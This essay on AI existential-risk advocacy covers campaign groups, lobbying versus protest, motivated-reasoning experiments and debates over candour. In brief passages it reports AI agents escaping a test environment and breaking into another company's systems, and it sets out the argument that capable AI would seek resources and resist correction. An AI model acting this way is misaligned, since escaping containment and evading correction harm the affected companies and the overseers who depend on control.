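# Political tactics for advocacy on existential risk from AI

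## Who campaigns on extinction risk from AI, and what they disagree about

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Advocates on existential risk from artificial intelligence try to get governments, companies and voters to act on the possibility that advanced AI could kill or permanently disempower humanity. They worry mainly about superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms humans at nearly all intellectual work. Several companies are openly trying to build it.

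The argument for the danger is roughly that developers train large AI systems instead of writing out their behaviour by hand, so nobody can tell from a finished system what it will aim at in situations it has never met. Its aims might differ somewhat from those its makers intended. More resources help with almost any aim and a shutdown hinders it, so a capable enough system would tend to acquire resources and avoid correction. People can intervene against a system weaker than they are, but they might fail against one that is better at planning, persuasion and hacking, and they might not get a second try. Recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems design and train their successors without human involvement, would leave less time to notice these problems.

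Many researchers do not accept the argument that AI threatens human extinction. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, but Hinton and Bengio warn of the danger while LeCun has dismissed it for years, as The Standard's *Doomers and boosters* recounts. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, most experts in universities and industry see no scientific support for claims of imminent danger to humanity. Those who do accept the argument disagree about political tactics, including whether to say "extinction" to a legislator or something milder, whether to ask for a halt or for reporting rules, whether to break the law, whether to side with a party, and whom to have as allies.

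### From web forums to street protest

The fear of extinction from AI took shape in a small internet subculture. In 2000, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught theorist, co-founded the organisation that became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He and others worked out the argument in blog posts and on the forum LessWrong. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who ran the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, brought it to general readers in 2014 with his book *Superintelligence*.

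Some people who took the danger seriously responded by building AI themselves. OpenAI's backers set it up in 2015 partly because they did not trust Google with advanced AI. Dario Amodei later left OpenAI to co-found Anthropic because he thought OpenAI was taking the risks too lightly. Protesters now gather outside both companies' offices.

Others tried to persuade elites. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that wealthy technology donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars over about a decade urging elite institutions to take the risk seriously, and the money created a supply of people who found jobs in laboratories, universities, think tanks and the US government. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* calls this the "inside game" and credits it with President Biden's executive order of October 2023, the UK's AI Security Institute, and the testing and transparency requirements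 in the EU's AI Act of 2024. It is hard to say how much of this the insiders caused, since officials had other reasons to want such rules. The gains were also fragile, as President Trump rescinded the order and the EU moved to dilute and delay its Act.

Public campaigning began in 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's release. Max Tegmark of the nonprofit Future of Life Institute organised an open letter calling for a six-month pause in developing the most advanced systems, and it drew thousands of signatures. A one-sentence statement on extinction risk followed, signed by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI (Business Standard, *How AI risks are deepening divisions across Silicon Valley and Washington*). Activists founded PauseAI the same year. By October 2026 the Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit behind the extinction statement, was supporting a campaign in which online video makers with more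 than 300 million combined subscribers called for a global slowdown through international agreements.

By then, events had already helped the campaigners a good deal. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software. On 8 September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused the AI companies of "gambling with our lives". According to TPR's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026), this prompted Amodei and other chief executives to call for a slowdown.

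### The camps in 2026

AI safety governance is a small field. In a mid-2026 essay, *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, the head of the French think tank CeSIA estimates that it has roughly 45 non-technical organisations and 500 people. By comparison, the UN climate convention had admitted 3,907 non-governmental observers by 2025.

Policy organisations such as Encode and the Secure AI Project work incrementally, seeking small laws that can pass now and building on them later. Both sponsored SB 53, the 2025 California law that requires large AI developers to publish their safety procedures and report serious incidents. Much of the appeal of such a law is that legislators can vote for it without holding any view on extinction. The obvious complaint is that a company can comply in full and still go on building superintelligence.

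MIRI and ControlAI warn openly of human extinction. Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, called their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and MIRI wants an international halt. ControlAI, a British nonprofit, compares the extinction risk to that of nuclear war on its home page, *Superintelligent AI*, and calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. It lobbies and also pays online creators to collaborate with it. The Philadelphia Inquirer found that one paid collaboration with an established creator drew 1.6 million views, while ControlAI's own YouTube channel drew just over 8,000 across 2025 and early 2026.

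PauseAI organises lawful protests for a pause in the development of the most advanced AI systems, and it forbids its members to do anything illegal. More than 300 people marched past the London offices of OpenAI, Google and Meta in February 2026, and hundreds marched again in November, according to Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI*. The group's volunteer sign-ups doubled to about 100 a week after the Hugging Face break-in and reached 681 in the week of Coxon's warning, according to *Pull the plug*, an unsigned report on the Argentine news site Formosa Deportiva. If those figures are right, PauseAI gains volunteers faster after bad news than through marches. Stop the AI Race, a campaign that rallied outside Anthropic's San Francisco office in March 2026, also protests lawfully.

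Stop AI and Pull the Plug go further and take direct action. Stop AI's members sit down in front of company entrances and accept arrest. Pull the Plug, a British group of about 300 members, interrupts industry events. In autumn 2026 its activists unfurled a banner at a London dinner during a speech by an executive of the chip maker Nvidia. The group fits this list imperfectly because extinction is not its main subject. Its *About Us* page covers industries, communities and the environment, and describes the group as not "anti-AI". A few individuals have gone on hunger strike, which is drastic but legal. On 2 December 2026 Elliot Callender, aged 22, was on the tenth day of a hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters when Pho (2026), in *From hunger strikes to human barricades*, remarked on the gap between the movement's urgency and its openness to drastic measures.

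Campaigners have also become involved in elections. Public First, a network of political committees founded by former members of Congress from both parties, supports candidates who favour safeguards on AI. Anthropic has given it money, so activists who regard Anthropic as part of the problem distrust it. Leading the Future, an opposing network of super PACs, supports candidates friendly to the AI industry and opposes those who want to regulate it. A super PAC is a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates or coordinate its spending with them. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, founded Leading the Future in August 2025 with more than $100 million in backing.

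Protest groups have less money than other campaigners. In *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*, Gates (2026) argues that funders have given grassroots groups far less than other parts of the field. Gates founded such a group, so is partly appealing on behalf of friends, but the claim fits how donors have spent their money.

### Two routes to policy

A politician may act on AI because she believes in the danger, or because she expects voters to punish her if she does nothing. Most of the tactics above aim at one of these motives. The CeSIA essay calls the first approach a "belief funnel" for policymakers and the second a "public incentive funnel".

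The belief route targets ministers and the advisers, officials and journalists around them, perhaps 100 to 1,000 people worldwide. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* sorts them into four levels. At Level 0 a policymaker knows that serious people are worried; at Level 1 she is convinced; at Level 2 she actively pushes for safety; at Level 3 she pushes even when she loses something by doing so. It counts 40 members of the US Congress, about 7%, who had publicly discussed loss of control or artificial general intelligence (AI at roughly human level), a number that was doubling about every five and a half months. Roughly three had reached Level 3. It argues that most of the rest have never had a conversation about the issue. Industry, by contrast, had 84 of the 97 meetings on AI that senior European Commission officials held in 2023, while civil society had 12.

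On this view, the remedy is to brief officials repeatedly. The essay cites experiments by David Broockman and Joshua Kalla in which ten-minute doorstep conversations shifted voters' attitudes by about 0.08 standard deviations, a very small amount, and infers that one half-hour meeting with a minister's chief of staff will do almost nothing. The experiments are weak evidence for this, because an official whose job is to be briefed may well be easier to persuade than a voter, or harder. The author also runs an organisation that does this sort of briefing, which the essay discloses. Still, a single meeting probably isn't enough.

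The public route works through salience, which is how much an issue affects a person's vote or actions, whichever side they take. 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that steers people towards work on AI risk, reports in its guide *Feel powerless about AI risk?* that large majorities in the US, Europe and Australia already think AI is advancing dangerously fast, but that the issue is not yet extremely important to them. Someone who worries about AI but votes on the price of food puts no pressure on AI policy. The charity argues that politicians fear being blamed for a disaster after ignoring warnings about it, so governments will do things that now look impossible once AI risk is among a country's top two or three concerns.

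One difficulty is that public pressure pushes governments to address what the public fears. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists working on AI safety, found that people rank existential risk lowest among their concerns about AI, below job losses and the effect on human relationships. A government facing angry voters could pass a law on chatbots and children and consider the matter closed. Something like this may have happened at the G7 in 2026, where child safety was the main AI risk that leaders prioritised and the ministerial declaration left out loss of control.

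Anton Leicht, a researcher who opposes building a mass movement, expects that people with crude proposals would take over a popular movement and that protesters would discredit the serious organisations. Cathy Rogers, who studies protest at the research group Social Change Lab, told Transformer that technical people underestimate how well the public understands complicated subjects. She points to climate campaigners, who made a lot of progress by sharing the goal of limiting warming, though they disagreed about nearly everything else. AI campaigners have no equivalent goal yet, because striking screenwriters, neighbours of a data centre and people who fear extinction want different things.

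The CeSIA essay calls the two funnels "mostly independent", which seems to understate how much they affect each other. Level 2 and Level 3 differ in willingness to accept political damage, and that damage is smaller when the public cares about the issue. When the public does demand a law, what officials already believe will determine what goes into it. A few campaigners bypass both routes. Hunger strikers have addressed the companies directly. In November 2026, four advocacy groups asked a San Francisco court to stop Anthropic, OpenAI and three other companies from developing new models, on the ground that the companies are causing a public nuisance, as Common Dreams' *Landmark Lawsuit Aims to Stop Big Tech’s Advanced, Unregulated, and ‘Insane’ AI* reports.

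### Some terms of the dispute

The Overton window is the range of policies that politicians can support without seeming extreme. Slowing AI down has moved into that range. In 2023 the idea came from an open letter; in September 2026 Amodei called for a global slowdown, Altman agreed with him, and Senator Bernie Sanders asked for an immediate pause and a permanent ban on superintelligence. President Trump rejected the calls to slow down, so the shift is not universal. It also came just after OpenAI's agents had broken into another company, so campaigners cannot take credit for all of it.

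Arguments about radicalism go wrong when they confuse a group's demands with its tactics. A radical demand is one far from current policy, such as a global halt. A radical tactic is a method that breaks norms or laws, such as a blockade. On 19 November 2026, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Coxon and other former laboratory researchers combined a radical demand with an ordinary tactic by holding a lawful rally outside its headquarters to call for a complete ban on recursive self-improvement. At noon, members of Stop AI blocked the entrance and police arrested four of them, according to KTVU's *Anthropic's Wall Street debut met with protests in San Francisco*. Pull the Plug combines a radical tactic with a moderate demand. It disrupts private dinners to campaign for citizens' assemblies, in which juries of ordinary people would make binding decisions about AI.

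Backlash is a loss of public support caused by a movement's own demands or actions. After someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, blamed the rhetoric of "doomers". If voters had then turned against AI regulation because of the attack, that would have been backlash, but an opponent's accusation is not evidence that this happened. Counter-mobilisation is organising and spending by opponents in response to a movement. It can grow without any loss of public support, for example if Leading the Future raised another $100 million while voters' views stayed the same.

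### Comparing AI with earlier causes

Campaigners on every side argue from history. Joseph Miller, who leads PauseAI UK, is encouraged by the British campaign against slavery, which changed public opinion quickly even though slavery was, as he says, deeply embedded in the economy. His American colleague Felix de Simone sees a warning in climate change, which became a partisan issue in the United States. Campaigners can easily pick cases whose outcomes suit their argument, so it helps to ask the same four questions of each: is the harm already visible, who bears the burden of the remedy, can one country act alone, and is there a deadline?

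Campaigners need visible harm to show people. Former slaves helped found the British abolition movement and could describe what had happened to them. Nobody can describe living through human extinction, so AI campaigners point to incidents such as the Hugging Face break-in, where the damage was tiny compared with extinction.

Who opposes a policy depends largely on whom it would hurt. Social Change Lab credits Insulate Britain, a group that blocked major roads, with drawing attention to home insulation and helping more moderate groups win policy changes. But insulation keeps householders warmer and threatens no powerful industry. A halt to frontier AI would hurt companies such as Anthropic, which investors valued at about $1.7 trillion in November 2026, and anyone who would have benefited from the halted systems.

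People disagree about whether the United States could stop superintelligence by passing a law, as Parliament could with Britain's own slave trade. 80,000 Hours thinks the United States could get most of the way, because only a few thousand people have the expertise and a handful of factories make the essential machines. But the charity's plan also needs either a treaty with China or some way to force China to stop.

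Campaigners also disagree about how much time they have. British abolitionists formed their committee in 1787, won the ban on the slave trade in 1807, and waited about three more decades for slavery to end. A campaigner who expects superintelligence decades from now could reasonably copy their method. But Coxon has warned that Anthropic could achieve recursive self-improvement by 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's $1.7 Trillion IPO Draws Protest Over 'Terrifying' Prospect of AI*, and a method that took twenty years would be of little use to a campaigner who believes him.

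## How campaigning affects the campaigners' own judgement

A campaigner has to decide whether to believe Coxon about 2027 before she can choose a method. While she campaigns, she has to keep judging how likely extinction is, whether a particular law would help, and which of her allies' claims are true. Many people on LessWrong have long suspected that political work makes people worse at this kind of judgement. If they are right, a movement could win over governments and then give them bad advice.

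The usual reference is Yudkowsky's short essay *Politics is the Mind-Killer* (2007). He observed that people who weigh evidence fairly at work can stop doing so once an issue has two sides and they belong to one. They treat arguments as soldiers, so criticising a bad argument for their own side feels like betrayal, and they defend every argument on their side and attack every argument on the other. Yudkowsky's explanation was that humans evolved in conditions where being on the wrong side of a political argument could get a person killed. He gave no evidence for this because he thought it too obvious to need any.

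"Politics is the Mind-Killer" mostly advises people who teach reasoning to take their examples from outside politics. Yudkowsky objected to a standard puzzle in AI about whether Richard Nixon, a Quaker and a Republican, must be a pacifist, because it distracts readers and needlessly annoys Republicans. He wrote that he was not asking anyone to be apolitical, and he called politics an important subject for individuals to reason about. He therefore did not contradict himself when he later campaigned for a halt to AI, though his worry that politics impairs people's reasoning applies to him as much as to anyone.

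Campaigning can distort campaigners' own judgement even when nobody lies. Suppose a volunteer at a rally hears another speaker say that an AI system "tried to escape", and she knows that engineers had told it to try. Correcting him would embarrass an ally and give opponents something to quote, so she lets it go. Newer volunteers believe and repeat the claim because nobody they trust has challenged it. When she speaks, the crowd cheers if she says that AI will kill everyone and goes quiet if she puts the chance "somewhere between 10% and 60%", so next time she leaves out the range. Whatever she ought to tell the public, repeating the more certain claim can change what she believes herself. After a year of this, most of her friends and perhaps her salary come from the movement, and a research result that should lower her estimate of the risk would put both in jeopardy.

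Groups also make an error that *Motivated reasoning, confirmation bias, and AI risk theory* (Herd, 2026) calls double-counting. If one campaigner raises her estimate of the risk because a respected colleague is alarmed, and a third person then treats both their views as evidence, he has counted the colleague's view twice. A room full of confident people may therefore hold only one or two independent opinions. Herd, who studied biases in intelligence analysis for a US government programme before he moved to AI safety, cites a 2011 experiment by Lorenz and colleagues in which people's guesses became less accurate once they could see one another's.

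### Experiments on politically motivated reasoning

Motivated reasoning is the largely unconscious tendency to believe what is comfortable or useful. In the best-known experiment on its political form, *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017) tested whether people disagree about politically charged facts because they are bad at handling evidence, or because they handle it selectively to stay in line with their own side.

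The researchers gave 1,111 American adults a test of numeracy, which covers skill with numbers and the habit of using it. Each participant then read a small table of results from an invented study. Some tables showed whether rashes got better or worse with and without a new skin cream. Others showed whether crime rose or fell in cities with and without a ban on carrying concealed handguns. They also swapped the column headings for some participants, so that the same numbers supported the opposite conclusion.

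Kahan and colleagues chose the numbers in their table so that the two most common shortcuts both gave the wrong answer, and 59% of participants got it wrong. To illustrate with made-up figures, suppose that 200 patients who used the cream improved and 80 got worse, while 100 patients who did not use it improved and 20 got worse. The cream seems to do harm, because only 71% of its users improved, against 83% of the others. But many people conclude that it works because 200 is the largest number.

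Numerate people did better on the skin cream problem whatever their politics, but on the gun ban problem they did better mainly when the right answer suited their side. The researchers estimated that, among people who had answered seven of the numeracy questions correctly, those whose politics fitted the right answer were 45 percentage points more likely to find it than those whose politics it contradicted. Among people who had answered three correctly, the gap was 25 points. Kahan and colleagues concluded that numerate partisans check the sums when the obvious answer is unwelcome and stop early when they like it. That would be alarming for a movement full of mathematicians and programmers, but even the original data were compatible with quite a small effect, because the 20-point difference between the two gaps had a margin of error of 16 points.

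Kahan's explanation depends on people's present incentives, not on our ancestors. One voter's opinion about guns has no effect on crime, but he can lose friends and even work for holding the wrong one. It therefore makes sense for him to believe what his friends believe, although everyone is worse off when a whole country does this. A professional campaigner's beliefs about AI may affect policy, which gives her a better reason to get them right, but she also has more friends and income to lose. It isn't obvious which matters more.

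Later studies have mostly failed to find that numeracy makes partisans' motivated reasoning worse. *Reasons and the "Motivated Numeracy Effect"* (Ballarini and Sloman, 2017) found motivated reasoning but no numeracy effect. Kahan objected, in an exchange on Andrew Gelman's statistics blog, *Dan Kahan tells this story* (2018), that the study differed from his in its design, sample size and diversity of participants. That objection is fair, but it is harder to make against *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning* (Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand, 2023), which used a large, nationally representative sample and five contentious issues. It found that numerate people read the table more accurately whether or not they liked the result. *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?*, a critique of Kahan's theory, lists four other studies that did not find the effect.

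The simpler bias held up better. Participants in the study by Stagnaro and colleagues were more accurate when the table suited their politics, even after the researchers controlled for their prior beliefs. But the bias does not appear on every political subject. *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning* reports no significant difference between Democrats and Republicans among 1,114 people who read data on masks, vaccines, lockdowns and the drug hydroxychloroquine. So partisanship seems to distort how people read evidence on some issues, but being good with numbers probably doesn't make this bias worse.

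A rival explanation is that people can respond differently to the same evidence without being biased. In Bayesian reasoning, a person multiplies her prior odds on a claim by the strength of the new evidence. Suppose a study's result is three times as likely if gun bans work than if they don't. Someone who started at 4 to 1 in favour of the claim that bans work moves to 12 to 1, and someone who started at 4 to 1 against moves to 4 to 3 against. Both have reasoned correctly, but they still disagree. It is also reasonable to check a surprising table more carefully than an expected one. Herd summarises a 2025 proof by Little that if researchers know a participant's party but not her beliefs, an unbiased reasoner with suitable prior beliefs could have produced whatever they observe.

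Yu and Opfer (2024), in *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data*, got results that partly fit this explanation. They fixed their methods in advance, tested 1,000 adults, and found motivated numeracy when they sorted people by prior attitude but not when they sorted them by political identity. But an attitude to gun control is partly a belief about what works and partly a preference, so the result does not settle whether the explanation is right.

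Experimenters can tell the two explanations apart by giving people a motive unrelated to their existing beliefs. Herd describes two studies that did this by deceiving the participants. Dawson and colleagues (2002) asked people to test a rule by choosing which cards to turn over. When the rule implied that they might die early, about half looked properly for cards that could disprove it, compared with about 15% otherwise. Hubeny, Nahon and Gawronski (2026) falsely told people that their personality matched some national character and put them on that country's team, and even this produced a small bias. Herd concludes that motivation probably accounts for much of the effect but not all of it, which seems about right.

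None of these experiments followed people before and after they became campaigners, so they can't rule out that people who are already certain are more likely to join a movement. The participants were mostly ordinary adults who spent a few minutes on a task. Perhaps the closest match to campaigners is a group in a 2006 study by Taber and Lodge, which Herd also describes. Participants were asked to rate political arguments and told to set their feelings aside. Those with strong views and more knowledge of the subject still showed a bias of 30 to 40%. They spent longer on the arguments they disliked, and used most of the extra time to find fault.

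Herd thinks AI risk is especially hard to judge well. Experts develop reliable intuitions where they get quick, clear feedback, as chess players and firefighters do, and nobody gets that about superintelligence. He also thinks that small biases in choosing, judging and remembering evidence multiply. He estimates that when a belief deserves 50% confidence, a very careful person will end up 58% confident in it, and someone who makes no effort and lives in an echo chamber will end up 97% confident. He says several of the inputs are guesses, so the figures only illustrate how biases could combine.

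### Do moderates stay better informed?

Shlegeris (2025), in *An epistemic advantage of working as a moderate*, argued that people who ask AI companies for small changes have better incentives to form true beliefs than people who ask the public for large ones. He was defending his own line of work, since he works at Redwood Research, a nonprofit that develops cheap safeguards for AI companies to adopt. But he also wrote that some of his best friends work on radical projects and that he might do so one day. By "radicals" he meant people who demand large changes, such as MIRI and PauseAI.

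Shlegeris's argument is mainly about audiences. He spends much of his time trying to persuade people who work at AI companies, who notice if he bluffs about the technology and think less of him for it. They question individual steps of an argument, so he has to be able to defend each one, and he expects some of these conversations to change his mind. He also asks for specific things, which lets him see whether he gets them.

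A radical mostly addresses legislators and the public, who know much less about AI than she does, won't listen for long, and are unlikely to catch her mistakes. She has to compete for attention and sound sure of herself, and she often works beside allies who share her demand for unrelated reasons. If a politician claims to agree with her, she may be unable to tell whether he means it. Shlegeris thinks these conditions have a large effect on radicals' judgement, and that radicals often seem sloppy and too ready to repeat slogans.

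He conceded that better incentives don't make the moderates' strategy correct, and that working inside an AI company carries serious risks for one's judgement. He had written the essay in about 20 minutes and later said he should have spent longer on it.

Yudkowsky replied under the essay that moderates had believed some very foolish things. He gave two examples from the circle around Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work. One was a report on "biological anchors", which forecast human-level AI partly from the computing power of the brain and gave 2050 as its median date. The other was the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's estimate of a roughly 5% risk of catastrophe from power-seeking AI. Yudkowsky argued that such moderates choose beliefs that sound reasonable to others, and that anyone who follows the evidence on a strange subject will end up looking extreme. He acknowledged that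 some people are extreme because they enjoy it.

These examples don't prove as much as Yudkowsky wanted. Other commenters pointed out that he had misdated the first report and misdescribed a step in Carlsmith's estimate, and he accepted the corrections. He also gave no precise forecast of his own, saying only that his median seemed to fall well before 2050. If his median was 2040, as one commenter supposed, then he gave human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving by that year, while the report gave it about 25%. Its arrival by 2040 would therefore favour his forecast by only two to one. If anything, the exchange slightly supports Shlegeris's view, since a radical got some facts wrong and a well-informed audience caught him, but it is a single anecdote.

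A better reply distinguished moderate beliefs from moderate strategies. One commenter held many political views outside the Overton window but voted for whichever ordinary party seemed less bad. Similarly, someone could put the chance of extinction at 90% but work on cheap safeguards because she thinks companies will accept nothing else. Yudkowsky's examples are about what people believed, whereas Shlegeris was writing about how they spend their working days, so both could be right. The reverse is also possible. Another commenter imagined someone who joins PauseAI's protests but still wants Anthropic's most thoughtful defenders to consider her well informed. She would keep many of the benefits that Shlegeris claims for moderates.

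Another commenter pointed out that physicists enjoy most of these benefits to an even greater degree, and that is no reason for campaigners to take up physics. Moderates may get better feedback because they ask easier questions. It is easier to find out which safeguard a company would pay for than how to stop several countries from racing each other. But better feedback doesn't help if they are asking the wrong questions. Shlegeris could answer that both camps need to know how AI works and how fast it is improving, and that moderates learn these things sooner.

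Moderates also face pressures. People find it hard to think that their friends are doing harm, and one commenter thought this was the root of regulatory capture, in which officials come to serve the industry they oversee. Another noted that the feedback moderates get reflects reality as company staff see it, so they may absorb the staff's idea of what is possible. Moderates can also lose their access. Shlegeris agreed that this limits what he can say in public, but said that he speaks bluntly in private, including in fairly large groups. That may protect his own judgement, but it does little for people outside those groups. One commenter alleged that people had learned to conform because of Open Philanthropy's unexplained grant decisions, but another said this did not match their own experience.

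Some campaigners did not recognise themselves in the essay. A PauseAI volunteer who had left a career in machine learning said the organisers of a recent campaign over Google DeepMind's broken promises on safety testing had considered how the company's staff would feel. But the volunteer also admitted that it was hard to have real conversations with people at the leading companies, and such conversations are much of what Shlegeris says radicals lack.

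Some of this should be testable. If Shlegeris is right, people who leave technical work for public campaigning should make more mistakes about AI afterwards than before, and campaigners who argue with experts every week should make fewer than those who don't. Comparing radicals with moderates at one moment would not be enough, because different sorts of people choose the two roles.

If Yudkowsky is right, moderates' estimates should start close to whatever sounds respectable and then keep moving in the same direction as evidence arrives. A good forecaster cannot predict the direction of her next revision, because she would already have made any change she could foresee. Carlsmith later raised his estimate from 5% to 10%, according to Herd, but an unbiased forecaster could easily make one such change. If friendship distorts judgement, people who work closely with one company should become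 more lenient towards it than towards its rivals. In the debate under Shlegeris's essay, both sides relied mostly on impressions of people they knew.

Shlegeris's argument is fairly convincing for facts that his listeners know, such as how companies train their models and which safeguards they would accept. It is less convincing for the chance that AI kills everyone, the question that most divides radicals from moderates, because nobody in those meetings knows the answer. An engineer can tell him that he has misunderstood a training method, but she has less authority to tell him that his 5% should be 50%, so even the best audience can do little to correct his estimate.

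### Remedies

One proposal is to separate research from campaigning, so that one organisation estimates the risk and another lobbies. A researcher whose job does not depend on the campaign can more easily publish an estimate that campaigners dislike. She may still share friends and donors with the campaigners, though, and the campaigners can ignore what she publishes. MIRI never made this separation. It helped develop the argument that AI threatens human extinction, and it now also campaigns on that argument.

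Crowds reward overconfidence, so campaigners could also publish forecasts that others can score using a method that penalises it. A common method, the Brier score, squares the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), so lower is better. Someone who gave 90% to an event that didn't happen scores 0.81, while someone who gave it 60% scores 0.36.

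There is decent evidence that some people can forecast well. In the psychologist Philip Tetlock's Good Judgment Project, people who broke questions into parts, updated often and calibrated their confidence consistently outperformed untrained experts. But they had plenty of past cases to learn from, and Herd doubts that their skill carries over to advanced AI. Scoring also works only for smaller predictions, such as "another company will report a break-in by its agents before June". If a prediction that superintelligence will kill everyone came true, nobody would be left to score it.

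Campaigners can guard against hindsight by stating in advance what would change their minds. When Yudkowsky's supporters said that the errors in the old forecasts had been obvious, one commenter replied that the time to show this is before the outcome is known. A campaigner could write down in January that she will halve her estimate of the risk if AI agents become much more capable that year and none breaks out of a test. That would make it harder for her to explain the result away in December, though she could still choose conditions she expects never to be met. Opponents could also quote her statement, and some allies would see it as disloyal, so the same pressures that distort her judgement would discourage her from writing it.

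Herd suggests some personal habits, which he calls speculative. People could state probabilities as ranges and give two estimates, one from their own reasoning and one that also counts other people's opinions, to reduce the double-counting. He also recommends politeness, because he thinks irritated people reason badly about whatever irritated them. Some of Yudkowsky's defenders disagree and think derision usefully warns readers away from bad work.

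Telling people to be objective probably isn't enough, since Taber and Lodge's participants remained biased after exactly that instruction. Changing how people see the evidence may do more. When Yu and Opfer showed data on number lines instead of in tables, people read it with 75% higher accuracy, whether or not it suited their politics. But neither these participants nor Tetlock's forecasters were campaigners, so we can only guess whether such methods would help someone whose friends and salary depend on the answer. Radical groups could also borrow part of Shlegeris's practice without softening their demands. PauseAI, for example, could pay a few sceptical engineers to look for mistakes in its leaflets before it prints them.

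## Whether to state the full concern or a softened version

Suppose a campaigner has checked her reasoning carefully and still thinks that AI will probably kill everyone. A Senate committee invites her to give evidence on a bill about AI and biological weapons. She could tell the senators what she expects, discuss only the bill, or stress a milder concern that she also holds, such as terrorists using AI to design a virus. She could also assure them that extinction is science fiction. That would be preference falsification, which means publicly professing a view one does not hold because one's real view seems unacceptable.

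### Deceiving and selecting

Hardly anyone in AI safety openly defends professing a false view, but people disagree about whether it is acceptable to stay silent or voice only milder concerns. In *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy* (2023), Connor Leahy, who ran the London AI company Conjecture, and his colleague Gabriel "Gabe" Alfour wrote that hiding beliefs "in ways that predictably leads people to believe false things" is lying. In a follow-up, *On Lies and Liars*, Alfour defined a lie as "anti-information", meaning anything, including an omission, that predictably makes people more wrong about the world or about what the speaker believes. He allowed exceptions, such as lying to a murderer about where a friend is hiding, or to strangers about one's private life.

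Other writers use the words more narrowly. The economics paper *Lying and deception in games* points out that people can deceive without lying, and that a lie deceives nobody if the listener ignores it. Don Fallis and Peter Lewis, quoted in *Maybe Lying Can't Exist*, deny that failing to reveal the whole truth always counts as deception. The researchers Huppert and Levine are closer to Alfour. According to the business school Chicago Booth, they count even dodging a question as dishonest if it fosters false beliefs.

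The label matters less than what the listener ends up believing. If the senators ask the campaigner only whether a reporting deadline is workable, and she answers only that, she has selected what to say, but they form no opinion about her view of extinction. If she talks for an hour about viruses and a senator asks whether that is her main worry, "it's a very serious one" would deceive him, although every word is true. Repetition can also deceive. After she has given the same partial evidence for three years, journalists will describe her as someone who worries about viruses, and she will know that her evidence gave them that impression.

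Eli Tyre, who had talked to a number of people in AI policy while evaluating grants, described this pattern in a comment on the Conjecture essay. He thought many of them said things they believed but left out other important beliefs that would make them less credible. His main example was people who argue for regulation by saying, sincerely, that AI could help someone make a biological weapon.

This kind of deception is hard to catch. Commenters under the same essay argued about Jason Matheny, the head of the think tank RAND, who answered "I don't know" when a senator asked about apocalyptic risks from AI and how soon they might arrive. One commenter thought the answer was misleading if Matheny held the views people in the field would expect. Another watched the recording and thought he was only expressing uncertainty about dates. A third thought he had avoided the question, which is hiding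 and not lying. Neither the commenters nor the senator knew what he privately believed.

### The case for candour

Leahy and Gabe argued that when some people keep quiet, it becomes harder for others to speak. They had met many people in AI safety who privately thought AI progress should stop but publicly promoted "responsible scaling policies", in which companies promise to add safeguards or pause once their models reach certain capabilities. When Leahy and Gabe called for a stop, people told them they were a minority even within AI safety. Suppose 60 of 100 specialists want a halt but only five say so. A legislator who counts public statements will conclude that 95 are content to carry on. The other 55 each protect their own credibility a little by keeping quiet, but their combined silence makes the five look like cranks.

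Some of the people the essay attacked denied hiding anything. Paul Christiano, a researcher it criticised by name, replied that he had often said slower development would be safer, though he usually added that it would be costly and politically difficult. Another commenter thought that many of the essay's targets believed good regulation could bring the risk below 10% without a halt. Leahy and Gabe did not say how many people privately agreed with them. OliviaJ had become more sympathetic to people who work with government after moving to Washington. In *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy*, she accepted that unstated beliefs make it harder for others to be honest, but thought "lying" and "cowardice" were the wrong words. That seems fair, since silence can harm others even if nobody has lied.

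Soares (2025), in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, argued that softened messages fail with the people they are meant to win over, because a modest request makes the stated danger look insincere. His example was SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. In Soares's summary, it more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. Soares thought politicians found it "fishy" that people who believed everyone might die were asking for annual reports, and concluded that the real subject was ordinary industrial regulation. J.D. Vance said that regulation would entrench the established technology companies and Senator Ted Cruz said it would put the United States behind China, but neither was talking about extinction.

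A friend of Soares who had helped write the bill drew the opposite lesson, that it might have become law if it had been slightly weaker. Soares admitted that the veto fits both explanations, so it isn't evidence for one over the other. He also recalled saying at the time that a franker bill would be less likely to pass but would help the public debate more. If he remembered correctly, he and his friend partly disagreed about what the bill was for.

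Soares used "courage" to mean naming the main danger plainly, which he thought people could do politely. He objected when someone who believes the danger is large calls it a "tail risk", or says it deserves attention even if the chance is very small. Those phrases come close to misstating the speaker's own probability, so a defender of selection could reject them too. He also thought that listeners notice when a speaker is ashamed of her belief, and learn to treat it as embarrassing themselves. One commenter agreed but warned against acting as if extinction were obvious to someone who has never considered it, since he may wonder whether the speaker thinks he is an idiot. It is better to tell him which parts of the argument most people find surprising.

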